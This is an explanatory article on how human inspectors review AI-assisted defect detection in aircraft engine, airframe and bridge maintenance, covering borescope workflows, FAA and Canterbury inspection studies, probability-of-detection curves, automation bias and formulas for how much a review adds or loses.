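# Human review of AI-assisted inspection in safety-critical maintenance: when it catches model errors and when it fails

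## How inspection works in maintenance, and what the AI tools do

Inspectors in safety-critical maintenance look for damage in parts whose failure could kill people, such as turbine blades, aircraft skins, rails, bridge girders and nuclear pipework. Much of the work is non-destructive testing (NDT), which means examining a part for flaws without damaging it, for example by ultrasound, eddy currents, X-rays, penetrant dye or eye. During the 2020s, engine makers and repair shops began to add machine-learning software that marks possible cracks, corrosion and other damage in the images or sensor data. A human inspector usually reviews the marks and makes the final decision. Whether that review catches the software's errors depends a good deal on how a shop organizes the work.

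### A borescope inspection, step by step

A borescope is a thin optical probe with a camera and a light that lets an inspector look inside an engine without taking it apart. In *Bowtie Methodology for Risk Analysis of Visual Borescope Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2019) studied borescope inspection at the Christchurch Engine Centre in New Zealand, which maintains more than 140 V2500 airliner engines a year. They watched the work and talked to 15 technicians. The centre's inspectors use the borescope while an engine is on the wing at the customer's site, when it arrives at the shop, and after reassembly and a test run. The arrival inspection finds the most defects, and the shop uses its result to decide whether to strip the engine down.

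The blades of a high-pressure turbine, for example, sit just behind the combustion chamber, and an inspector reaches them by steering a borescope probe through an access port. These ports are routinely less than 10 mm in diameter, according to Baker Hughes, whose Waygate Technologies business makes borescopes. The rotor turns so that the blades pass the camera one after another.

Many things can go wrong before anyone has looked for damage. Aust and Pons note that an inspector may use a probe tip that cannot reach a useful angle, or set the contrast too high or the light too low. They also list fine deposits from a dirty engine, which clog the tip and smear the picture. An inspector who does not know the engine well may check some blades twice and skip others.

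The inspector then searches for defects. *Borescope Inspection*, a US Navy training text, tells trainees to scan all the parts with one probe, use a second for areas the first cannot show, and use a third to look more closely at anything odd. It also warns that an inspector can work for only a limited number of hours before fatigue and boredom make the results questionable.

The search turns up indications, which are signals or marks in inspection data that may or may not be real defects. Deposits on a blade, for instance, can look like pitting or corrosion. If the inspector judges a mark to be damage, the next step is to measure it. Borescopes can do this with stereo images or optical phase shifting, but the inspector has to place the end points by hand, which *Automated Defect Detection and Decision-Support in Gas Turbine Blade Inspection* (2021) describes as slow. The inspector then compares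 the measurement with the limits in the engine manual.

An inspection ends with a disposition, which is the decision on what an indication is and whether the part may stay in service. For an engine on the wing, the practical choices are to keep flying it, keep flying it with more frequent inspections, or remove it for repair. An authorized person signs the record and takes on legal duties by signing.

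The manual divides a blade into zones, each with its own limits on the size and number of defects. Suppose, for illustration, that one zone allows damage 0.5 mm deep and the neighbouring zone only 0.2 mm. An inspector who measures a 0.4 mm notch correctly but assigns it to the wrong zone will still get the disposition wrong. Aust and Pons therefore count mislocation as a separate error. They also count it as an error when an inspector notices a defect, leaves it unmarked and forgets it before going back to it.

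The two basic errors are the miss, a real defect that is not reported, and the false call, a report of a defect that isn't there. (Aust and Pons label the miss a "true negative"; the standard term is false negative. They also count rejecting damage that is within limits as a false call.) A false call can waste money by sending a good blade to scrap, while a miss can return an unairworthy blade to service and lead to anything from a flight turning back to a fatal accident. Engineers describe how well a method avoids misses by its probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size, which they usually plot as a curve against size.

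### Where the model enters

The model runs after image capture, on live video or a recording. It usually draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around a suspicious area. Each box normally has a score for how strongly that part of the image resembles the damage in the training data, and the software draws the box only when the score passes a threshold that the maker or user has chosen. A flag is an indication that the model marks in this way for the inspector's attention.

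Inspectors may get very little from an AI tool beyond a box on the image. The commercial prototype in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* (2022), a University of Canterbury study, returned the image with a box marking what it had detected, or returned the image unchanged if it had detected nothing. An inspector cannot tell from an unchanged image whether the blade is clean or has a patch that scored just below the detection threshold.

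Some systems also estimate the size of a defect and suggest a disposition. *Automated Defect Detection and Decision-Support in Gas Turbine Blade Inspection* describes a program that does this for nicks, dents and tears on the edges of compressor blades. The limits for such damage apply to its depth into the blade, so the paper argues that the width of the box around the damage is a better estimate than the damage's longest dimension. The program compares the estimate with the manual's limits and recommends an action. It uses classical image processing, with no learned model. In a test on 60 blades, it had a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 46%, even though the blades were loose and photographed under better conditions than the inside of an engine allows. If the box is too narrow or in the wrong place, the recommended action can be wrong even when the program has the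 correct limits.

Software can also help with the steps before the search, where it needs much less judgement about damage. In April 2026, Waygate and GE Aerospace (2026) announced guided templates for borescope inspections of the GEnx, a widebody airliner engine. According to AviationPros' *GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies Debut New Automated Solution for Engine Inspections* (2026), the templates put example images and overlays on the borescope's screen so that inspectors take the recommended views of each turbine blade. This addresses bad angles and poor framing, but an inspector or a model could still miss a crack in the resulting images.

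### Three jobs for a human

Companies like to say that a human stays "in the loop", and the phrase can cover three quite different jobs.

An inspector may decide each case, using the model's output as advice. No part then returns to service until the inspector has examined the evidence and decided what to do with the part. A person may instead supervise the process, in which case the software's results take effect by default, but the supervisor watches and can stop or overrule it. Or a person may audit the software by reinspecting a sample of finished cases to estimate how often it is wrong.

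If the model draws no box on a cracked blade, an inspector who decides each case and also looks at the unflagged images has a real chance of finding the crack. A supervisor will probably find it only if something else prompts them to look. An auditor who checks a random one in twenty blades, for example, will probably not pick this one, but may learn over many months that the model misses cracks of this kind.

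A person's job title doesn't determine which of these roles they perform. Someone who signs for every blade but opens only the flagged images decides each case for the flagged blades and is at best a supervisor for the rest.

### Tools in use in 2026

In July 2026 the engine maker Pratt & Whitney announced that it was acquiring Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software analyses borescope video. Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX (2026), said that the engine maker had applied the software to the V2500 and had completed pilots on the GTF, a newer airliner engine, and on the F135, a military engine. The Polish technology site Geekweek reported that the software processes the footage and presents possible findings to the technician, who still makes the decision. Inspectors' feedback also goes back into the model to improve its classifications. This should help with errors that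 inspectors notice, but an error they accept produces no correction and may even go into the data as a confirmed result.

GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool photographs high-pressure turbine blades while the engine is on the wing. The camera locks into position, the tool counts and indexes each blade as it rotates into view, and the technician compares and measures the blades and decides whether each is serviceable (Stowe, 2025, *Safe at Home and in the Air*). GE Aerospace (2025) said that the tool had been in use on the GEnx for about three years and was going to more than a dozen company and customer sites for the LEAP, an engine for narrowbody aircraft.

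The company's robotic scanner inspects turbine disks, the heavy rotating parts that hold the blades, after they have been removed from the engine. Two robot arms with white-light optical scanners move over the whole surface, and the system assigns a numerical value to each dent, crack or patch of corrosion. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026) dates the first deployment to autumn 2024. An inspector can do other work during the scan, then examines the result on a screen and decides whether to accept, repair or reject the disk. Inspectors previously used a flashlight and a mirror, sometimes for 8 to 12 hours a day. *We Spy With Our Little Eyes* (Norris, 2024) quotes one of them on how much interpretation varied from person to person.

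All three arrangements leave the disposition to a person, and GE Aerospace's *AI in Action* states this as a company principle. The arrangements differ in what that person sees. The Blade Inspection Tool deserves particular attention because its AI guides technicians on which images to review. The software might pick the clearest view of every blade, in which case the technician still sees them all. Or it might pick out blades with suspected damage, in which case the technician may never see a blade that the model fails to flag. A GE Aerospace presentation describes the selection as using "machine vision-based defect recognition", which suggests the second method but doesn't prove it, so buyers should ask which one the tool uses.

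### Company figures and independent findings

The best-known figure for these tools is a halving of inspection time. GE Aerospace reported in a 2024 fact sheet that its Blade Inspection Tool cut processing time on the GEnx from 3 hours to 1.5 hours, compared with a standard borescope inspection. The company also claims better accuracy, but published no miss rate or false-call rate to support this. RTX also reports significantly shorter inspections but gives no figures. Time is easy to measure, and the saving may well be real. But a shop can save time by taking pictures faster or by having technicians look at fewer of them, and only the second changes a technician's chance of finding a defect.

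The detection figures that companies do publish need careful reading. *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope* (Alhart, 2024) announced a new model for compressor inspections. Its recall (the share of real defects that it flags) was 33.6% higher than the previous version's, and its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 13.5% higher. The announcement gives no starting values, so readers can't calculate how many defects the new model misses. Its headline also presents the gain in precision as a cut of more than 13% in false alerts, which doesn't follow.

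Suppose the old model flagged 60 of 100 defects and raised 60 false flags, for a precision of 50%. If both published gains are relative increases, the new model flags about 80 of the 100 defects at a precision of about 57%, which means about 61 false flags. Only the two percentage gains come from the companies; the other figures are illustrative. In this example the new model is clearly better, but it still misses about 20 defects and gives inspectors slightly more false flags to clear.

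There is little independent evidence on how well these tools perform. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* tested 50 people from an engine shop, 18 of whom inspected parts daily, and gave the same images to software. The people did better than the software on both photographs of loose blades and borescope images. With physical blades, a 3D scanner did better than the people but took much longer. The borescope set held only 20 images, the researchers had deliberately included borderline damage, and the AI was a prototype from 2022 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the products on sale in 2026. The study also did not test inspectors working with the software's boxes on the screen, which is how the industry uses these tools.

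In that study, human accuracy was 84.0% when people could handle the blade, 76.2% from photographs of loose blades and 63.8% from borescope images. The sets of blades differed, so the gaps are approximate, but they suggest that inspectors who have only a picture lose information they cannot recover by looking more carefully.

Companies add a reviewer to catch the model's errors, but the reviewer usually works from the same images as the model. If a dirty probe tip has blurred a crack out of the image, both will probably miss it. GE Aerospace calls its disk scanner "a second set of eyes". It would be one if an inspector also examined the disk separately, but an inspector who examines only the scan is making a second judgement from the same images.

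The reviewer also sees those pictures with the model's output laid over them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of searching and checking for oneself. It can produce omission errors, in which the inspector misses what the aid did not flag, and commission errors, in which the inspector accepts what the aid got wrong. Attempts to reduce it in experiments have had mixed success. The central question in setting up or judging such a review is therefore how many of the model's errors the reviewer will find and how many of its correct flags the reviewer will reject.

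## Measuring what inspectors and models miss on their own

To measure what a reviewer adds, a shop needs to know how often the inspector misses defects without the model and how often the model misses them without the inspector. It can find out by testing each on parts whose flaws the testers already know. Ideally, the testers count false calls as well as misses and use the same parts for both tests, since the choice of flaws greatly affects the results.

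### From hits and misses to a POD curve

In a hit/miss trial, an inspector examines parts with flaws of known size, and the testers write down 1 for each hit and 0 for each miss. Large flaws mostly get a 1, small ones mostly a 0, and the sizes in between get a mixture. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, then fits a smooth curve to the record:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

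Here a is the flaw size and ln is the natural logarithm. The method uses the values of b0 and b1 that make the observed hits and misses most probable. A larger b1 gives a steeper curve, and changing b0 with b1 fixed shifts the curve towards smaller or larger flaws. Engineers usually summarize the curve by a50 and a90, the flaw sizes at which the POD is 50% and 90%.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives a50 and a90 for each of 12 airline inspectors who looked for cracks by eye. One inspector, for example, had an a50 of 0.10 inch and an a90 of 0.20 inch. The expression b0 + b1 ln a must equal 0 at a50 and ln 9, or 2.197, at a90, because a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. So b1 = 2.197 / ln(0.20/0.10) = 3.17, and b0 = −3.17 × ln 0.10 = 7.30. For a crack 0.15 inch long, just under 4 mm, the expression equals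 7.30 − 6.01 = 1.29, which gives a POD of 78%.

Another inspector had an a50 of 0.30 inch and an a90 of 0.91 inch. The same steps give b1 = 1.98, b0 = 2.38 and a POD of 20% for the same crack. The a50 and a90 values come from the experiment, but the two percentages are approximate because the FAA's analysts fitted a slightly different curve, called a probit.

A trial estimates a90 from one sample of flaws, and a different sample would give a different estimate. Engineers therefore often quote a90/95, the upper 95% confidence limit on the flaw size that an inspection finds 90% of the time. If the testers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the limits they calculated would be at or above the true a90. Suppose the first inspector's trial, which gave an a90 of 0.20 inch, has a standard error of 0.15 in ln a90. Then a90/95 is 0.20 × exp(1.645 × 0.15), or about 0.26 inch, and a cautious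 shop would plan on that size. Adding flaws to the trial narrows the gap between a90 and a90/95.

A trial can also use flaws of a single size. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 has shown a POD of at least 90% at that size with 95% confidence, because an inspector with a true POD of exactly 90% would find all 29 only about 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). If the inspector misses one, the trial needs 46 flaws for the same result.

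### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

Floyd Spencer of Sandia National Laboratories led the FAA experiment, with help from the inspection researcher Colin Drury. Twelve working inspectors from four US airlines each spent two days in a hangar in Albuquerque doing ten inspection tasks. Most were on a Boeing 737 with real damage. One task used manufactured panels that imitated a lap splice, the joint where two sheets of fuselage skin overlap. The panels had 117 cracks at the rivets that were at least 0.05 inch long. The rivet heads hid any shorter cracks.

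Each inspector found between 22 and 77 of the 117 cracks in the panels. Eleven of the 12 inspectors had an a90 between 0.16 and 0.36 inch, and the other, described in the example above, had an a90 of 0.91 inch. In an earlier experiment with the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection, which detects cracks by how they disturb electric currents in the metal, reached 90% detection at about 0.10 inch.

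The table gives the results for four of the twelve.

| Inspector | Panel cracks found (of 117) | False calls on the panels | a90 on the panels (inches) | Flaws found on the aircraft (of 64) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 0.91 | 34 |
| 6 | 73 | 40 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 7 | 69 | 2 | 0.18 | 28 |
| 9 | 77 | 29 | 0.16 | 10 |

Inspectors 6 and 7 had almost the same a90, but Inspector 6 made 20 times as many false calls. A POD curve doesn't show this, so a baseline needs a false-call rate next to it. (All the inspectors said that they would want to check their calls with eddy current or a similar method, so a false call here mostly meant an extra test.)

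Inspector 9 found the most cracks on the panels but the fewest flaws on the aircraft, while Inspector 2 found the fewest cracks on the panels and tied for the most flaws on the aircraft. A shop therefore can't rank its inspectors once, on whatever test pieces it has, and assume the ranking holds for other work.

The FAA team also watched videos of the panel task to separate searching from deciding. If an inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or their head for another view, the team assumed the inspector had noticed something and was judging it. If the inspector passed a cracked rivet without such a pause, the team counted a search failure. By this measure, the inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. Most were good at judging what they had noticed. Inspector 2 was the clear exception, reporting a crack at only 44% of the cracked rivets he had stopped at. On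 the aircraft he had found 12 of the 13 most obvious flaws, so the analysts suspected that the cracks in the panels didn't look the way he expected cracks to look.

A model's flag shows inspectors where to look, so it can help those who would otherwise overlook a crack, but it helps much less when they see the crack and mistake it for a scratch.

The analysts also pooled all 12 inspectors into one curve for the panels. Its a50 was 0.13 inch (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.14). This narrow interval describes only how precisely the trial measured the group, and just three of the 12 inspectors had an individual a50 inside it. A pooled a90/95 has the same limitation, so a shop that relies on one should ask how far its weakest inspector is from the group's curve.

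On the aircraft, crack length was a poor guide to detection. A POD curve for the less obvious cracks had an a50 of 4.5 inches, with a confidence interval from 2 to 72 inches, which is too wide to be useful. The cracks were in many different structures, some much harder to see than others. For example, all 12 inspectors reported a frame that had broken right through, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about five inches away. At least one inspector remarked that the whole frame would need splicing anyway and moved on, so some of these "misses" may be cracks that inspectors saw but chose not to report.

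These results don't estimate how much dangerous damage airlines overlook, because many of the cracks were smaller than the size that manufacturers and airlines treat as detectable when they set inspection schedules. Twelve people is also a small sample when they differ this much. The FAA's analysts calculated that the median a90 of a second group of 12 would have to be 27% lower or 37% higher before a standard test could tell the two groups apart. A shop that compared 12 inspectors using a new tool with 12 working without it could easily fail to detect a 20% improvement.

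Later studies suggest that the spread was not just chance in one small sample. In *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, Wenner and Spencer had 42 inspectors examine six areas of a Boeing 737. These inspectors also varied widely in the time they took, the calls they made and the flaws they detected.

### Bridges and engine blades

Bridge inspectors' performance also varied widely in Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, which fitted probability-of-detection (POD) curves to 30 hands-on inspections of full-size steel specimens with known fatigue cracks, in conditions meant to represent work on a real bridge. In *Human factors affecting visual inspection of fatigue cracking in steel bridges*, Campbell, Connor and colleagues (2020) analysed detection rates and false calls for 30 inspectors over 147 specimens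 to see which human factors explained the differences.

The most detailed figures for engine blades come from Aust and Pons's group at the University of Canterbury. In *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance of Aircraft Engine Blades*, Aust, Pons and Mitrovic (2022) showed images of blades to 50 people from an engine shop. On borescope images, inspectors were correct 66.7% of the time, engineers 63.4% and assembly workers 60.7%. Accuracy varied more within each group than between groups, with standard deviations of 12 to 21 percentage points within groups.

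Accuracy depended more on the camera's view of the blade than on the viewer's job. It ranged from 51.0% to 87.5% across eight views. People found bent or dented edges 96% to 100% of the time in six of the views but only 20% in the worst one. Severity also had a large effect. People found 30% of the mildest surface damage and 98% of the most severe.

The type of defect made the biggest difference. People found 95.5% of tears and 100% of nicks, but 19% of dents in the blade surface and 11% of cracks. The figure for cracks is alarming, though rates for single defect types can depend on very few images. The 100% for nicks appears to come from one image, because the spread in the scores for naming the defect is exactly what 50 right-or-wrong answers to a single item would produce. In *Comparison of Visual and Visual–Tactile Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021),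 six people who looked at blades on a screen found 58.3% of the nicks.

That smaller study is another reason not to use job titles as a baseline. On screen, the two inspectors scored 69.2% and 57.1%, and the two assembly operators scored 76.9% and 84.6%. Six people are too few to show that assembly operators are better in general. But in a separate FAA experiment on 16 of the lap-splice panels, 12 qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks and 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers found 45%, so the inspectors' advantage was small.

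People also sometimes change their answers when they inspect the same part again. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* reports that the Canterbury participants gave the same answer 82.5% of the time when they saw the same blade twice, and puts their agreement with each other at 15.4%. The second figure is presumably the share of blades on which the whole group agreed, since two people guessing yes or no would agree about half the time.

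### What the models miss

The same paper is one of the few to test people and software on the same blades, and as the previous section noted, the people did better than the software on images. Its review of earlier work found only one other comparison of people and machines in industrial inspection, a 1983 test by Drury and Sinclair on small steel cylinders, in which people also did better overall. The AI prototype matched the people on tears, did much worse on nicks and dents, and found no bends. It did worse on badly lit blades and seemed to do better in the centre of the picture than in the corners. It also marked harmless deposits as damage, although its false-call rate was half that of the people.

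Software gave the same result every time it processed the same image. This makes it easy to test, but running it again on that image won't find a defect it missed the first time, whereas an inspector who looks again sometimes does.

*Automated Multi-Camera Inspection System for Aircraft* (Rice, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent baseline, from Singapore. It describes a system that photographs the upper surface of a parked aircraft with cameras on the hangar's ceiling or walls and passes possible defects to a person. The team tested four kinds of model on images of missing screws, hairline cracks and open latches. Faster R-CNN is an object detector that they trained on images of the defects. Grounding DINO is a general detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. GPT-4o is a multimodal model from OpenAI that takes images as well as text. The fourth is a set of specialized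 detectors that the team built. Each cell in the table gives recall, then precision.

| Model | Missing screws | Hairline cracks | Open latches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 88% / 63% | 61% / 56% | 98% / 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% / 25% | 75% / 49% | 100% / 58% |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 61% | 43% / 54% | 31% / 99% |
| Team's own detectors | 81% / 90% | 90% / 88% | 96% / 91% |

Grounding DINO found every missing screw, but three out of four of its missing-screw flags were wrong. GPT-4o was almost always right when it reported an open latch, but it missed more than two thirds of them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it several times, so these results are weak evidence of how a current multimodal model would perform. They do show that a general model can miss many cases of one defect and raise many false alarms for another on the same aircraft, which is a reason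 to ask for results by defect type.

The team's own detectors have the best balance of recall and precision, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. Rice and colleagues call these detectors "zero-shot", as they do GPT-4o and Grounding DINO. The term normally means that a model has had no training examples for the task, but at least two of the team's detectors contain classifiers that need training, and the team doesn't say which images they were trained on. If those images came from the same aircraft as the test images, the team's detectors had an advantage they would lose on a different aircraft.

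All these models work on photographs. Someone buying an ultrasonic or eddy-current model needs a baseline from the same kind of signal, on the material and geometry the shop inspects.

### Why published accuracy overstates field performance

Even an honest accuracy figure may say little about a shop's own work, because accuracy depends on how many of the test parts have damage. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies* also tested a simpler image-processing program on photographs of loose blades. It found 42.2% of the defects and wrongly flagged 27.8% of the undamaged blades, for an accuracy of 48.8%, since most of the test blades had damage. Now suppose, for illustration, that only 2 blades in 100 have damage. The same program, with the same two error rates, would have an accuracy of about 72%. A program that called every blade undamaged would score 98%. Buyers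 should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-call rate separately. (How rare defects affect the choice of threshold is a subject for later.)

Test sets also tend to be small. The 90% recall for hairline cracks in the Singapore study comes from 73 test images. If each image showed one crack, the true recall could plausibly lie between about 81% and 95%, so the detector might miss between one crack in 20 and nearly one in five. Grounding DINO had a perfect score on open latches, but with only 52 images, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%.

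Scoring rules can also overstate a model's performance. Many evaluations count a hit whenever the model flags an image that contains a defect, so a model can get credit for a crack when its box is around an oil stain on the other side of the blade. An inspector who looks only inside the box will miss the crack. Scoring rules affect inspectors' results too. The FAA analysts calculated each a90 twice, once counting every missed crack and once ignoring a missed crack if the inspector had called another one at the same rivet. The second method changed little for most inspectors, but it lowered one inspector's a90 from 0.46 to 0.26 inch.

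Real defects are scarce and nobody wants to keep cracked parts in circulation, so testers often make their own flaws by cutting notches or growing cracks in the laboratory. A machined notch is usually easier to find than a fatigue crack because it is wider and more regular. A model trained and tested on notches may have learned to find only notches. Artificial flaws can also mislead in the other direction, as Inspector 2's results on the FAA panels suggest.

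Finally, the shop's parts, lights and cameras will differ from those in the test. The image-processing program did best against a white background and struggled with shiny blades, whose edges stood out less. Dirt on the edges was the main cause of its false calls. These conditions are unrelated to damage, and all of them can change when a shop buys a new lamp or changes how it washes its engines. Randomly splitting images into training and test sets hides the effect of such changes, because pictures of the same aircraft under the same lights end up in both sets. A fairer test keeps all images of some engines or aircraft out of the training set, and preferably includes some images from a different camera.

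Some shop conditions are easier for a model than test conditions. The AI prototype in the Canterbury study was tested on single borescope images, but in use it would get video showing each blade in several frames from slightly different angles, so it would probably find more defects. The only way to know is to run the model on the shop's own recordings and compare its flags with a reliable reference, such as an inspection of the same blades after the engine is disassembled.

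### Listing where errors enter

A baseline counts errors but doesn't show where in the job they arise. Engineers can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify where errors could arise. They divide a job into steps, list the ways each step could go wrong, and record the causes, effects and existing safeguards.

*Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (Bertovic, 2018) examines the risks in inspecting canisters that will hold spent nuclear fuel in Sweden and Finland. In mechanised testing, a machine moves the probe and records the signals, while an inspector sets up the equipment and evaluates the data. *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context* (Enkvist, Edland and Svenson, 1999), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, notes that ultrasonic results can vary between operators and from one occasion to the next. Mechanised testing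 appeals because a machine scans more precisely and the inspector can go back to the recording. Many engineers concluded that human error had become a minor issue.

Between 2009 and 2011, groups of four or five experts analysed ultrasonic, radiographic, eddy-current and remote visual testing, spending a day or more on each method. They found 68 ways data collection can fail and 90 ways evaluation can fail. The first two columns of the table give examples from their analysis. The last column is an inference about what a typical model test, run on stored and labelled images, would reveal.

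| Step | Possible failure | Would a test on stored images reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the part | The operator scans the wrong part, or has it the wrong way round | No |
| Scanning | Conditions change between calibration and the scan | Only if the set includes such scans |
| Opening the data | The inspector selects the wrong file or the wrong area | No |
| Finding indications | The inspector misses a defect or makes a false call | Yes |
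| Characterizing them | The inspector takes a defect for a signal from the part's normal shape | Yes, if the test scores the type of indication |
| Sizing and locating | The inspector records the wrong size or position | Only if the test scores both |
| Deciding | The inspector accepts a part that is outside limits | Only if the test includes the limits |

A model's published recall usually covers only the fourth row. The failures in the rows above it still happen when the shop adds a model, and some of them can cause both the model and the reviewer to miss a defect. For example, if someone opens the wrong file, the model may correctly find no defect in it, and the inspector may correctly agree.

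Bertovic also points out that inspectors can find data collection errors during evaluation, while evaluation errors are harder to catch because few later steps could reveal them. The experts suggested both automated detection and a second, independent inspector as safeguards. Bertovic is wary of both, since inspectors may trust the software too readily, and two colleagues who know each other may each put in less effort because the other is there.

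The experts who listed the failures were mostly the people developing the inspection methods, which were still unfinished, so they thought of more problems with equipment and training than with management. The analysis gives no failure rates. An FMEA also considers failures one at a time, which works better for equipment than for review. Listing the model and the inspector on separate lines makes them look like two independent chances to catch a crack, but one dirty probe tip can cause both to miss it.

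## Working out how much a human check can add

A shop that has measured its inspector and its model separately doesn't know how many defects they will find together. A short formula gives that number, which can be fewer than the model would find alone.

### Detection after review

Call the model's miss rate m. The model then flags a share 1 − m of the real defects. When the inspector examines the flags, some correct ones get rejected by mistake. The wrongful dismissal share, w, is the share of the model's correct flags that the inspector rejects, so (1 − m)(1 − w) of the defects remain after this step. The inspector may also find defects that the model missed. The recovery share, r, is the share of the model's misses that the inspector finds, and it adds m × r. Detection after review, D, is therefore

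D = (1 − m)(1 − w) + m r

Without review, the detection rate would be 1 − m. Review changes that rate by m r − (1 − m) w, so review raises detection only if m r is larger than (1 − m) w.

In an illustrative example, a model inspects 1,000 cracked blades and misses 10% of them, so it flags 900. An inspector with w = 0.05 wrongly rejects 45 of those, which leaves 855. If the inspector finds 30 of the 100 cracks that the model missed (r = 0.30), the total is 885, so D = 0.885. The shop would have found 15 more cracks by acting on every flag and skipping the review. With r = 0.60, the inspector finds 60 of the 100 and D rises to 0.915. The review breaks even at r = 0.45.

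This model makes nine correct flags for every miss, so an inspector has nine chances to lose a crack for every chance to recover one. Even an inspector who rejects only one correct flag in 20 can therefore lose more cracks than they recover. The ratio rises as the model improves. The table gives the share of misses that an inspector must recover to break even, which is w(1 − m)/m.

| Model's miss rate (m) | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
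| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2% | 12% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 5% | 19% | 95% | Impossible |
| 2% | 49% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the model misses 2% of defects, an inspector who rejects 5% of its correct flags will lower the overall detection rate, even if the inspector finds every defect the model missed. With a good model, a shop may therefore gain more by preventing inspectors from rejecting correct flags than by asking them to search harder.

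Some inspectors reject a lot of real damage. If Inspector 2 in the FAA experiment had judged a model's flags as he judged the cracked rivets he stopped at, w would have been 0.56, and his review would have cut even a perfect model's detection rate by more than half.

A reviewer who opens only the flagged images has a recovery share of zero. D is then (1 − m)(1 − w), so the review can't raise detection.

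All three quantities can differ between types of defect, and an average hides this. Suppose a model misses 2% of tears and 40% of shallow cracks, and the inspector wrongly rejects 5% of correct flags for both. Review helps with cracks if the inspector recovers more than 7.5% of the missed ones. For tears, the inspector would reject more correct flags than there are missed tears to recover, so review could not help. A shop in this position might accept every tear flag and spend the inspector's time looking for cracks.

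The formula for D has the same form as one that *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) takes from Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion model. In that model, a person needs less evidence to report a target if the aid has indicated one, and more if it has not. This is sensible when the aid is reasonably accurate, but it means that an inspector who knows the AI has flagged nothing will probably find fewer of the defects it missed than the same inspector would find without it.

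### False calls after review

A shop may want a review even if D falls slightly, because inspectors also clear false flags. Let f be the share of sound parts that the model flags, c the share of those false flags that the inspector clears, and u the share of unflagged sound parts that the inspector wrongly reports. The false-call rate after review, F, is

F = f(1 − c) + (1 − f) u

Review lowers the false-call rate if f c is larger than (1 − f) u.

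Suppose a shop inspects 10,000 sound blades and 100 cracked ones. The model flags 8% of the sound blades, or 800. The inspector clears three quarters of these and wrongly reports 1% of the other 9,200, leaving 200 + 92 = 292 false calls. The review therefore removes 508 false calls, but with m = 0.10, w = 0.05 and r = 0.30, it also misses 1.5 more cracks on average than the model alone would, or one for about every 340 false calls avoided.

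If a false call costs ten minutes with an eddy-current probe and the missed crack is in a turbine disk, few engineers would accept this trade. They might accept it if each false call takes an engine off the wing and another inspection is due well before the crack could become dangerous. (The number of flags that inspectors have to clear depends on the threshold, which a later section covers.)

### Why multiplying miss rates misleads

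Shops rarely know r, and they can't reliably work it out from separate tests of the model and the inspector. If the model misses 10% of defects and the inspector misses 20%, it doesn't follow that only 2% (0.10 × 0.20) get past both. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections*, a web page on the statistics of NDT, calls a similar calculation a widespread misconception. In its example, people assume that two inspections with a POD of 90% each must have a combined POD of 99%.

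Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning the inspector is no more likely to miss a defect the model missed than one it found. If the model misses 10% of defects and the inspector misses 70% of those, both miss 7% of all defects (0.10 × 0.70). Testing the model and the inspector separately would give the same results in either case, as this illustrative table for 1,000 defects shows.

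| | Independent errors | Dependent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects the model misses | 100 | 100 |
| Defects the inspector misses | 200 | 200 |
| Inspector's misses among the 900 the model found | 180 | 130 |
| Defects both miss | 20 | 70 |

With these two miss rates, the share that the model and the inspector both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. To measure it, a shop has to test both on the same parts and compare their misses part by part. Even a moderate correlation between their misses can make the human check less useful. The 7% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4.

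Both the 2% and the 7% also assume that the shop counts a defect as found if either the model or the inspector reports it (w = 0 in the formula for D). Under this rule, false calls from either one also count. If the model flags 8% of sound parts, the inspector independently flags 5% of all sound parts, and neither can be overruled, then 12.6% of sound parts get a false call.

One cause of dependence is a shared image, as with the dirty probe tip. Separate images would help with that, but some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of cracks are easy and 20% are hard. The model misses 2.5% of the easy cracks and 40% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The inspector misses 10% of the easy cracks and 60% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 5% of all cracks.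 That is two and a half times the 2% found by multiplying the overall miss rates, although neither has influenced the other. The rate is higher because most of the model's misses are hard cracks, which the inspector also tends to miss.

People and software don't always find the same things hard. For example, an inspector could probably have found many of the bent edges that the AI prototype in the Canterbury study missed.

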